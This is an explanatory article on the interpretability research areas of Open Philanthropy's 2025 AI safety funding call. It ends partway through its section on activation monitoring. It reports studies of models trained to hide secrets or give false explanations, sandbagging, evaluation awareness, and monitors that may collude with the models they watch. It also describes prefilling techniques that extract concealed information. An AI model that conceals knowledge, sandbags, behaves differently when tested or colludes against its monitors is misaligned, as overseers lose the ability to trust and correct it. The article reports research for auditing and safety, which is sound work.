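# The interpretability research areas in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical AI safety research

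## The 2025 call and how it divided interpretability

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Developers train a large language model (LLM) by adjusting billions of numerical weights until it predicts text well and behaves roughly as they want. They do not write the rules it follows, and no one can read the weights as a program. Interpretability researchers try to understand how the model works, or at least enough to predict, monitor or change what it does. This matters to AI safety because a model might act well in every test and badly later, and researchers might find the problem in its internals before it appears in its answers.

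On 6 February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a US philanthropic funder, opened a call for research proposals in technical AI safety. (It was renamed Coefficient Giving that November.) Jake Mendel, Max Nadeau and Peter Favaloro wrote the call, which listed 21 research areas. Eight concern the internals of models, or ways to build models that are easier to interpret. Open Philanthropy had included interpretability in a 2021 call, but this time the authors split it into separate areas, each with its own description and, in most cases, its own conditions.

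### Money, dates and process

The main page of the call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), sets out a plan to spend roughly $40 million over five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically fall between $50,000 and $5 million. At the small end, Open Philanthropy offered to pay research expenses, such as access to commercial models or rented computing power. It also offered to fund single projects of six months to two years, new academic laboratories, existing research nonprofits, and new organisations, whose founders would face more checks and a higher bar. Overheads could not exceed 10% of direct costs.

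Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy aimed to respond within two weeks, then invited the more promising applicants to send research plans, a timeline and a budget. For a small grant, these documents and a short video call would usually be enough; for a larger one, the staff wanted to talk through their main doubts. According to the later wording of the call, they hoped to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), the version online while applications were open, counted the two months from the application itself, which gave the staff somewhat less time.

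The deadline was 15 April 2025, but Open Philanthropy kept the form open until 15 July, mainly for applicants it had told to revise and resubmit. Other late applicants could also use the form but faced a high bar. Open Philanthropy first set a 15 July deadline for full proposals, then dropped it, saying it would consider proposals into August and September, but that its staff would be moving to other work and its standard for acceptance would rise.

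Applicants did not need a track record in safety research, and graduate students could apply, but projects had to study LLMs or yield insights that could plausibly carry over to them. In its announcement on the forum LessWrong, Open Philanthropy (2025) asked people to apply even if they were unsure of the fit. It described the call as partly an experiment to learn how much demand there was for such funding.

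Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), short for "technical AI safety request for proposals", is a companion page that describes the areas in detail. This research guide lists eligibility criteria, which a proposal in the area must meet, and nice-to-have criteria, which the funder prefers but does not require. When Open Philanthropy (2025) posted the guide to the AI Alignment Forum, it said the guide contained about a hundred example projects and links to hundreds of papers and blog posts. It also recommended the guide to technical people who were new to the field, so someone who never applied could still use it as an overview of open problems.

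### The basic concepts

A few terms recur in all eight areas, and one example can introduce most of them. Suppose a language model reads two questions, "Where is the station?" and "Où est la gare ?", and each of its layers works with only four numbers at a time instead of the thousands a real model uses. All the figures that follow are made up for illustration.

An activation is the set of numbers a network computes at an internal layer while processing an input. At the question mark, the tenth layer of the imaginary model holds (0.2, 1.2, 0.5, 0.1) for the English question and (1.5, 1.2, 0, 2.0) for the French one. Unlike the weights, which are the same for every input, the activations change with every word.

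A feature is a variable that the network represents internally and uses in its computation. "This text is in French" is a feature of the imaginary model if the model's activations carry that information and its later layers use it to choose the next word. Many researchers assume that a model represents each feature as a direction in the space of activations, a claim known as the linear representation hypothesis. In this example, the direction for French is (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8). To measure how strongly the feature is present, one multiplies the activation by the direction, entry by entry, and adds up the results. The French question scores 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 2.0 = 2.5. The English one scores 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2.

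A researcher who did not know this direction could look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. She would collect a thousand sentences, label each as French or not, record the model's activations on them and fit weights that separate the two groups. If the fitted weights were (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) with a threshold of 1, the probe would flag the French question but not the English one. In safety work, the label might be "this answer is false" or "this code cheats on its tests". A successful probe shows that one can work out the property from the activation, but not that the model uses the property, and several of the call's rules depend on this distinction.

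Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. If the researcher adds 2.5 times the French direction to the activation of the English question, she gets (1.7, 1.2, 0.5, 2.1), and the score for French rises from 0.2 to 2.7. If later layers use that direction, the model may answer an English question in French without being asked to.

Probes need labels, so they find only what a researcher has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without them. It is a second, smaller network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few active units from a large dictionary. Each unit *i* has a direction *dᵢ* and, for a given activation *a*, a strength *fᵢ* of zero or more. The rebuilt activation *â* is the sum of all *fᵢdᵢ* (plus, in most designs, a constant). In a common version, training minimises

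‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*

where the first term measures the error of the reconstruction and the second is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero. The number λ sets the balance between the two. For the French question a dictionary of sixteen units might use only two: unit 3, with the direction (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8), at strength 2.5, and unit 11, with the direction (0, 1, 0, 0), at strength 1.2. Together they give back (1.5, 1.2, 0, 2.0). The researcher then reads through the texts on which each unit is active and finds that unit 3 goes with French and unit 11 with questions. The reconstruction is exact here only because the example is so small.

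Probing, steering and sparse autoencoders are white-box techniques, which use a model's weights or internal activations. Black-box techniques don't use the internals. For example, a black-box way to get French answers from the imaginary model is to write "Answer in French" in the prompt. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the wanted behaviour, is harder to classify because it changes the weights, but the person doing it doesn't need to know what they encode. Open Philanthropy treats ordinary fine-tuning, like prompting, as a baseline for white-box steering, meaning an existing method that steering must be compared with. If the prompt produced French answers 99 times in 100 and steering did so 90 times, steering would have done worse than the baseline, even if the researcher had learned a lot about layer ten from it.

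The comparison between interpretability and black-box methods runs through the whole call. In its synopsis of the research areas, Open Philanthropy wrote that real-world applications of interpretability had so far been limited and that researchers had found few cases in which it beat black-box methods. It wanted to fund attempts to change this, as well as more basic work whose usefulness such comparisons could not yet measure, which is one reason the eight areas have such different requirements.

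### Eight areas in two clusters

Seven of the eight areas are in the authors' "Model transparency" cluster, and the last is in "Trust from first principles". In the table, a star marks the authors' favourite topics and a dagger marks topics for which they said they had a high bar.

| Area | Cluster | Mark | What an applicant has to deliver | Eligibility criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques | Model transparency | Star | A test of white-box methods on a practical task | Yes |
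| Activation monitoring | Model transparency | None | A probe or other monitor that catches bad actions at run time | Yes |
| Finding feature representations | Model transparency | None | A way to find features that addresses a limit of sparse autoencoders | Yes |
| Toy models for interpretability | Model transparency | None | A toy model of an unexplained phenomenon, or a small network fully reverse engineered | Yes, one for each kind of project |
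| Externalizing reasoning | Model transparency | None | A training method that moves a model's reasoning into written text | Yes |
| Interpretability benchmarks | Model transparency | None | Standard tasks on which to compare methods | None |
| More transparent architectures | Model transparency | Dagger | A language model of a new design that is easier to interpret | Yes |
| White-box estimation of rare misbehavior | Trust from first principles | Star | A method that estimates how probable a very rare output is | None |

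The entry on toy models refers to small, simplified networks that researchers build to study one aspect of large models. The entry on externalizing reasoning concerns the two places where an LLM can reason. These are the forward pass, a single run through the layers that yields the next word or piece of a word, and the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. People can read the chain of thought far more easily than the forward pass.

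Open Philanthropy set much stricter eligibility criteria in some areas than in others. In the applications and monitoring areas, applicants have to compare their method with strong rival methods, which can take as much work as developing the new method itself. In the search for features, they only have to state clearly which blind spot or limitation of the existing approach the project addresses. For benchmarks and rare misbehavior, the guide lists only preferences, so applicants could not fail on a formal condition, but the preferences are specific enough to show what the evaluators hoped to receive. One preference for rare misbehavior is a setting where plain random sampling can still produce the right answer, known as ground truth, so that researchers can check the estimate from a more sophisticated method against it.

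Although estimating rare misbehavior is labeled a white-box problem, Open Philanthropy placed it under "Trust from first principles" rather than in the transparency cluster. It explained this with a comparison to engineering. People trust nuclear power plants and orbital rockets because validated theories predict how they will behave, and nobody establishes their safety by trial and error alone. Model transparency is one route to similar confidence in AI, but Open Philanthropy thought that human understanding might not be necessary for it. "Trust from first principles" therefore covers research that seeks the benefits of interpretability without requiring anyone to understand a particular model in full detail.

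The estimation problem fits that description. Suppose a model produces a certain dangerous output once in a billion runs. A million random runs would probably not produce it. A researcher who knows how the model's activations are distributed might still calculate the probability, and the calculation could be sound even if she could not say what any single direction in the activations stands for. The result is a number, whereas most work in the transparency cluster aims at an explanation, an alarm or a changed behaviour. The other area in estimation's cluster, the theoretical study of inductive biases (the tendencies of training to favour some solutions over others), has the same character.

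The separation also follows from the two scenarios that motivated the whole call. In the first, AI systems of roughly human ability come into wide use within a few years and need supervision. Partial tools help here, and the transparency cluster is explicitly open to what Open Philanthropy calls "useful kludges". In the second, systems far exceed human ability and can outwit many of the safeguards that worked before. For that case, Open Philanthropy wanted a way to predict how a model will act in new settings. It considered either making the model's internal structure more transparent to people or developing theory that does not depend on human understanding.

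### What the marks mean

Open Philanthropy assigned eight stars and three daggers across the 21 areas. Four of the stars went to the adversarial machine learning cluster, which has five areas. The transparency cluster has seven areas but only one star, for applications. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to fund a wide range of interpretability work but was especially interested in projects that apply existing techniques. It also starred rare misbehavior, with the qualification that the area was a favourite "for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds". People who read only the LessWrong announcement would have missed the stars for applications and rare misbehavior, because its list shows stars only in the first two clusters.

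The authors gave two reasons for marking transparent architectures with a dagger. They judged that the topic had historically exerted "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and they admitted that they might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. A rejected applicant could not easily have known which reason had counted against them.

Open Philanthropy wrote that the list as a whole was biased toward areas its grant evaluators knew, that it was not meant to identify the objectively most important directions, and that the priorities would probably change. The fellowship programme MATS takes on junior grantmakers for the same team, and its *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes Mendel as a former research scientist at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and Nadeau as a former researcher on robustness and interpretability.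 Both co-wrote the call, and their research experience may help to explain why the interpretability areas are so finely divided and the daggered ones so cautiously worded. The number of areas does not measure how much interpretability matters compared with other kinds of safety research. When the authors published the guide on the forum, they asked readers to criticise their priorities, both between areas and within them.

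### Where borderline projects belong

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its clusters overlap, and in a few places it told applicants explicitly where a project should go. For example, suppose a researcher has found a direction in a model's activations that is associated with deceptive answers. She can measure the direction at run time and raise an alarm when the score is high, or she can steer the model by subtracting the direction from its activations to try to make it more honest. Open Philanthropy accepts the alarm under activation monitoring but excludes steering there, since that area is for classifiers of bad actions. Steering belongs under applications of white-box techniques, where it is the first suggested use. Applicants in that area have to compare steering with prompting and fine-tuning, whereas the alarm has to be compared with other classifiers.

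Open Philanthropy's other explicit rule excludes probes for things that the model does not itself represent from the area for finding feature representations. The area's purpose is to understand the computation in the network, and a flexible probe can do some computation of its own. For example, if a model's activations hold two digits of a number separately, a nonlinear probe could learn from them whether the sum of the digits is even, although the model never computes the sum. It would be wrong to report "evenness of the sum" as a feature of the model, because the probe did the computation.

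A monitor, by contrast, can be useful whether or not the model "knows" what is going on. The guide's example is a probe that detects jailbreaking, in which someone uses a specially written input to get a model to break its developers' rules. A reliable probe would give the operator a useful warning. Open Philanthropy therefore says that such a project may be in scope for applications of white-box techniques or for activation monitoring, but the applicant would still have to meet the criteria of the chosen area.

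The Applications area also introduces topics that other areas cover in detail. Its suggested projects include better probes, better estimates of rare outputs and the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model, and the guide refers the reader to the relevant area for each. Knowledge removal is covered in the adversarial cluster under "Robust unlearning", which sets a stricter test in which a red team with full access to the weights tries to recover what the method was supposed to erase.

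Other areas overlap. The search for cases where the linear representation hypothesis fails appears under both feature representations and toy models. A benchmark for probes is an example project in activation monitoring but could also go under benchmarks. The synopsis of transparent architectures mentions moving more reasoning into the chain of thought, which is also the subject of externalizing reasoning. The marks give some guidance on this last overlap, because Open Philanthropy encouraged applicants who were weighing several areas to avoid those with a dagger. For large projects on transparent architectures or externalizing reasoning, it also reserved the right to apply the criteria for "moonshots", its term for entirely new research programmes on aligning superintelligent systems. Those criteria include a strong record of progress in a difficult field.

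Applicants risked little by choosing the wrong area, because Open Philanthropy set no limit on expressions of interest and expected to fund some research outside the 21 areas, although it gave priority to proposals within them.

### The grants on record

It is hard to establish how much of the money reached interpretability. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that all of its giving to technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. It says the call contributed to this increase, and that the organisation changed its approval process for the call so that the team could move faster. The letter doesn't give a total for the call or a breakdown by research area. MATS reports that the team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, but that figure also covers everything the team funded that year. If Open Philanthropy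 spent exactly the planned $40 million on the call, that would be about a quarter of the $157 million, but it had left room to spend more, and the letter does not say whether it did.

Individual grant records provide only a little more information. Good Ventures, a foundation and Coefficient Giving's largest funding partner, lists $1.1 million for Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, as a grant made through the call. The money supports collaborations with outside researchers on projects related to the call, but the entry does not single out interpretability.

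Longterm Wiki's *Grant*, a third-party copy of a grant record, lists $743,500 for Stanford University in April 2025, for interpretability research led by Christopher Potts. The date falls within the period of the call, and the record lists the payment as a gift, a form that Open Philanthropy was willing to use for universities under the call to keep overheads down. But the record does not mention the call, and Open Philanthropy was also making AI safety grants by other routes that year. The grant is evidence that Open Philanthropy funded interpretability in 2025, but it is not known to have come from the call.

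## Applications of white-box techniques: beating the best black-box method

There were few known cases of interpretability beating black-box methods, so Open Philanthropy set one eligibility criterion for this area, which was that applicants compare the strongest white-box and black-box baselines available for their task. They didn't have to understand a whole network first. Open Philanthropy argued that partial understanding could already reduce risk, and that working toward practical goals was a good way to improve the techniques.

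Much of the task list concerns steering. Besides the comparison with prompting and fine-tuning, Open Philanthropy wanted a test of some researchers' claim that steering generalises better than either method from a small set of good examples. It also asked for situations in which prompting and fine-tuning fail and steering might succeed. It suggested tasks that need a long, detailed prompt, and models that "double down" by continuing to conceal information despite explicit prompting.

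Another task was to draw out a model's full ability during capability tests, including by catching sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Open Philanthropy suggested that a good interpretation might show which parts of the weights are noise, which researchers could then remove to improve performance. Researchers could also use a model's internals to look for inputs that make it misbehave. The remaining tasks (unlearning, probes and estimating rare outputs) overlap with other areas.

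### What a fair comparison requires

A comparison starts with an objective and a set of affordances. The objective is a measurable result, such as fewer biased answers at the same level of accuracy. The affordances are what the researcher may use to achieve it. Open Philanthropy mentions data and access to the model, and computing power is another.

Which method performs best can depend on the access and data available. A customer who can use a model only through a chat window cannot steer it. Someone with the weights can steer the model but can also fine-tune it, so a study that leaves out fine-tuning has not compared steering with the best alternative. Similarly, if a steering method learns from a hundred labelled examples, the competing prompt should be allowed to include some of them.

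Suppose a researcher wants a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer, without becoming evasive about questions it can answer. She has the model's weights, 100 labelled examples and enough computing power for 80 trials of each method (all figures here are invented). She builds a steering direction from the examples, tries it at eight layers and ten strengths, and picks the best of the 80 settings on a small validation set. On 1,000 new questions, the steered model responds correctly 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the original model. Adding the sentence "Say so if you are unsure" at the top of the original model's prompt raises its score to 64%, so steering seems to beat prompting by 16 points.

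But she spent only a minute writing the sentence. When she develops prompts with the same 100 examples and 80 trials, the best one explains what counts as knowing, quotes a dozen of the examples and scores 82%. Fine-tuning on the examples scores 81%. Chance alone could produce differences of one or two points on 1,000 questions, so the three methods perform about equally and the white-box method no longer has a clear lead.

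She then checks for side effects with a general knowledge test. The original model and the model with the tuned prompt both score 70%, the fine-tuned model scores 69%, and the steered model scores 66%, so steering is the least attractive of the three methods. Finally, she divides the 80 trials between prompts and weaker steering strengths and tests them together. The combination scores 87% on the task and 69% on general knowledge, so the white-box method does contribute something. Open Philanthropy allowed for the possibility that combining a white-box and a black-box technique may beat either alone, even when the black-box technique is the better of the two.

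Equal effort is hard to define, because testing a prompt takes seconds, while a fine-tuning run can take hours. Researchers can equalise the number of trials, the computing power or the working time, but they should choose which before they see the results.

### Steering

The guide's example of a disappointing result is a 2024 Anthropic case study in which Durmus and colleagues steered a model with SAE features to reduce social bias. According to Open Philanthropy, the technique did not outperform prompt engineering. It also had side effects. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) lists the study among several that found a trade-off between controlling a model and preserving its capabilities.

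Karvonen and colleagues had more success in another 2024 study that the guide cites. They compared SAE steering with ordinary activation steering and prompting as ways to stop models from using regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, when writing code. Wu and colleagues describe the SAE result as Pareto-optimal, meaning that no competing method did better on one measure without doing worse on another. The task suits steering because a prompt for it has to be long and detailed. Open Philanthropy would also like to see comparisons with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, so the study may not have tested SAE steering against every strong alternative.

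Both studies concern a single application. Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare many methods on many concepts. They published it in January 2025, shortly before the call opened, and Open Philanthropy partly funded the work. They used two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from a public list of labels for SAE features. For each concept, they produced 144 training examples, half of which expressed the concept.

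To test steering, they took ordinary instructions and used each method to make the model bring the concept, for example the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer. A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so a model that rambles about the bridge and ignores the question scores zero. The measure therefore accounts for some of the side effects.

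For each steering method, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the best on five instructions and reported its score on five others. Prompting has no strength to adjust, but a language model wrote a dedicated prompt for every concept. They also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen text with the concept above a randomly chosen text without it, so 0.5 is chance.

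| Method | How it works | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model writes an instruction, or judges the text | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tuning through a small learned edit to activations | 0.741 | Not tested |
| LoRA | Fine-tuning through small additions to the weights | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction, trained to detect and steer at once | 0.543 | 0.938 |
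| Difference in means | Average activation with the concept minus average without | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | The feature whose label names the concept | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | The direction that best separates the examples | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting was the best steering method, and its lead was wider on the larger model. At layer 10 of the smaller model, prompting scored 0.698 and ReFT-r1, a method Wu and colleagues introduced, scored 0.633. At the better of the two layers in the larger model, prompting scored 1.075 and ReFT-r1 scored 0.630. A steering method that almost matches prompting on a small model may therefore fall behind on a larger one that follows instructions better.

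The probe recognised concepts almost as well as any method but was nearly useless for steering, which is the clearest sign that detection and control are different problems. The best white-box detectors' small lead over prompting shows little, because a classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model, scored 0.914.

Sparse autoencoders did badly in both columns, but Wu and colleagues attributed this partly to their features' labels, which an automatic pipeline had written. The labels tended to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. If a label is wrong, steering with the feature will produce the wrong concept, however well the feature works.

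Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this explanation. They labelled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They gave a feature of the Gemma-2-9B autoencoder a tag if it was active mainly on posts with that tag, and kept the 50 best matches per forum. They then fixed each feature at a high value while the model answered instructions, and scored the answers with AxBench's method. For several forums, SAE steering matched LoRA's AxBench score on this model, about 0.6. Randomly chosen features with their old labels did about as badly as in AxBench.

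This makes it likely that poor labels explain much of the original result, but it doesn't show that SAEs now rival fine-tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, where LoRA had to steer toward different, often more awkward concepts, and LoRA was also much weaker than LoReFT on this model. In their own test, prompting also improved with the simpler labels and stayed ahead of SAEs. Their pipeline starts with the features that best match a tag, whereas a developer usually starts with a concept, which the dictionary may not contain. The pipeline also needs labelled data, which SAEs were meant to make unnecessary. They present choosing the steering strength separately for each feature as a departure from AxBench, although Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept there.

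Jørgensen and Hansen remark that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train models to follow prompts. For anyone who just wants the model to behave differently, that training is a reason to use prompting. But it also suggests that white-box methods might have a better chance where a model has learned not to cooperate.

### Finding what a model conceals

If a model uses a piece of knowledge, it must represent that knowledge somewhere in its activations, even if it denies having it. This gives white-box methods a plausible advantage over questioning the model. Researchers test for this advantage with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a secret and another group tries to find it. In a well-known game from 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it.

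*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) built on that format with three families of models. One family gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another follows an instruction written in its prompt in Base64, a simple text encoding, but refuses to reveal what it says. The third gives advice suited to a woman, or to a man, while denying that it knows the user's gender. The auditor, a smaller language model, saw one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of one technique, then had to guess the secret.

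The white-box techniques included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which translates an activation from a middle layer into the words the model would predict from it. The most successful black-box techniques relied on prefilling. In the simpler version, the researchers began the model's answer with "My secret is:" and let it continue. In the other, which they took from Marks and colleagues, they had the model write the user's next message, on the theory that it had learned to keep the secret only when writing as the assistant.

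With direct questions about the secret, prefilling let the auditor succeed more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped in these two settings, but less. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues extracted the same kind of information from the original models, before the secret training. It gave the auditor almost no help, so the white-box tools had found real information about the secret. Almost nothing worked on the secret word at first. Success rose notably when the researchers combined prefilling with a request for the word in another language, or with random noise added to the activations. Combining prefilling with noise mixes black-box and white-box methods, as Open Philanthropy had suggested.

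Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker white-box results by noting that a model can decline to name its secret without retrieving it, so its activations may contain no trace of the secret when it refuses. Their black-box methods need more access than many outsiders have, because ordinary chat services don't let users write the start of the model's answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found a similar ranking on 56 models with hidden behaviours. Prompting tools that draw on a second model outperformed every white-box tool.

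The most careful test in white-box methods' favour is a benchmark from April 2026. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, start from a flaw in earlier comparisons that they call the elicitation confounder. If a good question could have drawn the secret out of the model, a white-box tool that finds it may only have made up for poor questioning. They set a limit on what a tool can add. Let *D* be the questions and answers that the auditor has already seen, *V* any explanation that the model has given, *W* the output of the white-box tool, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's answer to it. Then, for the best possible predictor,

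accuracy with *W* − accuracy without *W* ≤ √(½ · I(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

The term I(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*) measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has everything else. If it is zero, the tool cannot help a perfect predictor. If it is 0.02 nats (the natural unit of information), the tool can add at most √0.01 = 0.1, or ten percentage points. Real auditors are not perfect predictors, so a tool might still help them by making known information easier to use.

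Zhong and colleagues controlled *V* directly. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed attributes. Each copy followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of the attributes. A third of the copies learned to explain their true rule, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other attributes, and the rest learned only to answer. An auditor made of two language models received ten decisions and the output of one tool, guessed the rule and predicted 90 more decisions. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly.

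| What the auditor received | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Plus the model's explanations, drawn out by prefilling | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Plus gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Ten decisions, with a search through possible trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

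Gradients measure how much a small change in each attribute would shift the model's decision, and relevance patching is a refined way of scoring each attribute's influence. When the model explained itself truthfully, its explanation helped the auditor more than any white-box technique. When it gave no explanation or a false one, relevance patching added about four to five points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which follows chains of features through the network, added almost nothing. Relevance patching had a larger advantage when the auditor knew less, about ten points with three decisions instead of ten.

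This is a real white-box gain under controlled conditions, but the result in the last row of the table weakens it. The method there uses no internals; it searches for decision trees consistent with the ten decisions and combines their votes. In the false-explanation case it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching, well inside the margin of error. It has an unfair advantage because it starts from the correct assumption that the rule is a tree, and Zhong and colleagues included it for calibration, not as a competitor. Still, an auditor who guessed the form of the rule correctly could have obtained most of the benefit without the weights.

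### Audits before release

Such games are meant as practice for auditing real models. In late 2025, Cywiński and colleagues wrote that external auditors generally had only black-box access to models before release, although some researchers had called for more. Most outside auditors therefore could not use white-box methods, even if those methods worked better. Developers have the weights, so they can use both kinds.

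One possible use is to counter evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, the audit is weak evidence of how it will behave with customers. Auditors can respond with a black-box method, such as making the test more realistic, or with a white-box method, which finds the direction associated with being tested and steers against it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the white-box procedure for six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The researchers find the direction with a probe and scale it to the average size of the activations at that layer before adding or subtracting it. A strength of 1 therefore means an addition as large as a typical activation, which makes strengths easier to compare between layers and models. A separate language model judges how much awareness of a test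 each answer shows.

It is hard to know what steering has changed. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Steering with features related to scheming made the model more aware of evaluations, but steering with features related to sycophancy, the tendency to please, raised awareness by a similar amount. Without that comparison, the researchers could have mistaken a broader effect for one specific to scheming.

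Auditors face the same problem when they suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. If the model then misbehaves more, it may have been hiding that behaviour, or the intervention may have damaged it. To tell which, they need to repeat the experiment with steering vectors of the same size for random directions and unrelated concepts. They should also run the more realistic test without steering, since it might expose the same behaviour.

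### Whether the premise still holds

Prompting is still the better way to steer a model toward an ordinary concept, as the 2025 call assumed. Better labels have improved sparse autoencoders, but they remain behind. The most promising exceptions are narrow tasks that are awkward to describe in a prompt, such as avoiding regular expressions.

For hidden knowledge, whether white-box techniques beat black-box ones depends on whether the model can be made to reveal what it knows. Prefilling, a black-box method, beats the white-box tools when it works. Gradient-based methods have a modest advantage when the model's explanations are absent or false, as in parts of Pando, though it isn't yet clear how much of that advantage would remain against the best black-box auditor.

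It is less clear whether white-box techniques beat the best black-box method at eliciting capabilities. Sandbagging models and the secret-keeping models of Cywiński and colleagues both hold back something they have, but a sandbagging model withholds skill rather than facts. A method's success at finding a secret word is therefore little evidence that it can restore a model's full performance on a difficult programming task.

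Prompting is a poor baseline for unlearning, because a prompt can tell a model not to discuss a subject but leaves the knowledge in the weights. Ordinary fine-tuning is a stronger baseline for white-box unlearning methods, though Open Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that existing unlearning methods of every kind "utterly fail". Probes are the strongest candidates for practical use, but they have to outperform other classifiers. For rare outputs, Open Philanthropy cites a comparison by Wu and Hilton in which a black-box sampling method outperformed a white-box one.

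### Reusable tests and informative failures

One of Open Philanthropy's two nice-to-have criteria is that applicants should, where feasible, turn their metric into a benchmark that others can reproduce. Such benchmarks let later researchers check the original conclusions without starting again. For example, researchers have reused AxBench's scoring and Pando's trained models.

The other is to investigate failure. Open Philanthropy expected many of the safety goals in this area to be out of reach because the best existing techniques did not describe a network's computation faithfully enough. It wanted to know what the obstacles were. Reporting only that method A lost to method B doesn't help much, since the cause could be the method, the tuning, the auditor or the test itself.

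Zhong and colleagues, for example, analyzed what explained the differences between the importance scores that each tool assigned to attributes. For relevance patching, whether the attribute belonged to the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation. For the logit lens, rule membership explained about 2%, while the identity of the attribute explained 47%. The logit lens gave certain attributes high scores whether or not they affected the decision. It showed what the input was about but not how the model used that information, a problem that developers of new tools can work on.

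They also tested whether better engineering would help. An AI agent spent about 25 hours and roughly $600 trying 78 variants of the auditor. It improved on relevance patching by only one or two points and found no new source of information, so poor tuning is a less likely explanation for the failures.

Zhong and colleagues argue that a negative result in a simple setting is informative because real audits are harder. If a tool cannot find a three-attribute rule in a small model, they see little reason to expect it to find a subtle objective in a large one. The argument is stronger because relevance patching succeeded, which shows that the information was there to find. But it depends on the small model being representative of real ones.

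Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, question this assumption. A model organism is a model deliberately trained to have a flaw so that researchers can test methods for finding it. The three researchers examined 80 of the Pando models and found that the training had damaged them. On average, the models scored only about 86% as high as the original model on general conversation. When the researchers used a gentler method to train new models with the same hidden rules, general ability recovered, and the logit lens improved most on the models that had recovered most. This correlation doesn't show that the logit lens would beat black-box methods on undamaged models, but the damage may explain some of its poor record in Pando.

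Training can also produce false successes. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues had trained two of their families only on the secret and on denying it. This left traces throughout the activations, and white-box tools looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word. The researchers then added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. Wang and colleagues advise against adding such data indiscriminately, because in some of their tests it came with worse conversation and less natural reasoning. They prefer to train on pairs of better and worse answers, then blend the resulting weights with the original ones:

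*W* = (1 − *q*) *W*₀ + *q* *W*₁

*W*₀ is the original model, *W*₁ is the model with the flaw, and *q* is a number between 0 and 1. The flaw is at full strength when *q* = 1 and absent when *q* = 0. The researcher looks for a value of *q* at which the model still shows the flaw reliably but otherwise resembles the original, then compares white-box and black-box methods on that model.

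## Activation monitoring: testing probes against other classifiers

Developers can't read everything a deployed model writes, so they use automatic monitors to flag possible problems. Many of these monitors are language models that read the deployed model's input and output text. In its activation monitoring area, Open Philanthropy wanted monitors that use the model's activations, usually through a probe. It thought these might do better when a text monitor is weaker than the model it watches, misses subtle faults in the output, or colludes with the model.

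Researchers had trained probes to detect false statements, hazardous information and code that tampers with its own tests. But as far as Open Philanthropy knew, nobody had shown the probes' "usefulness for realistic oversight applications".

### The rival depends on the labels

Applicants had to compare their probe with strong baselines, and the right baseline depended on how many labelled examples they had. With many examples, it was the monitored model itself, fine-tuned on them as a classifier. This baseline is hard to beat because it starts with the same information that is available in the activations. Fine-tuning can also adjust billions of weights, whereas training a simple probe adjusts a few thousand. With few examples, the baseline could instead be a model given only a prompt explaining what to look for.

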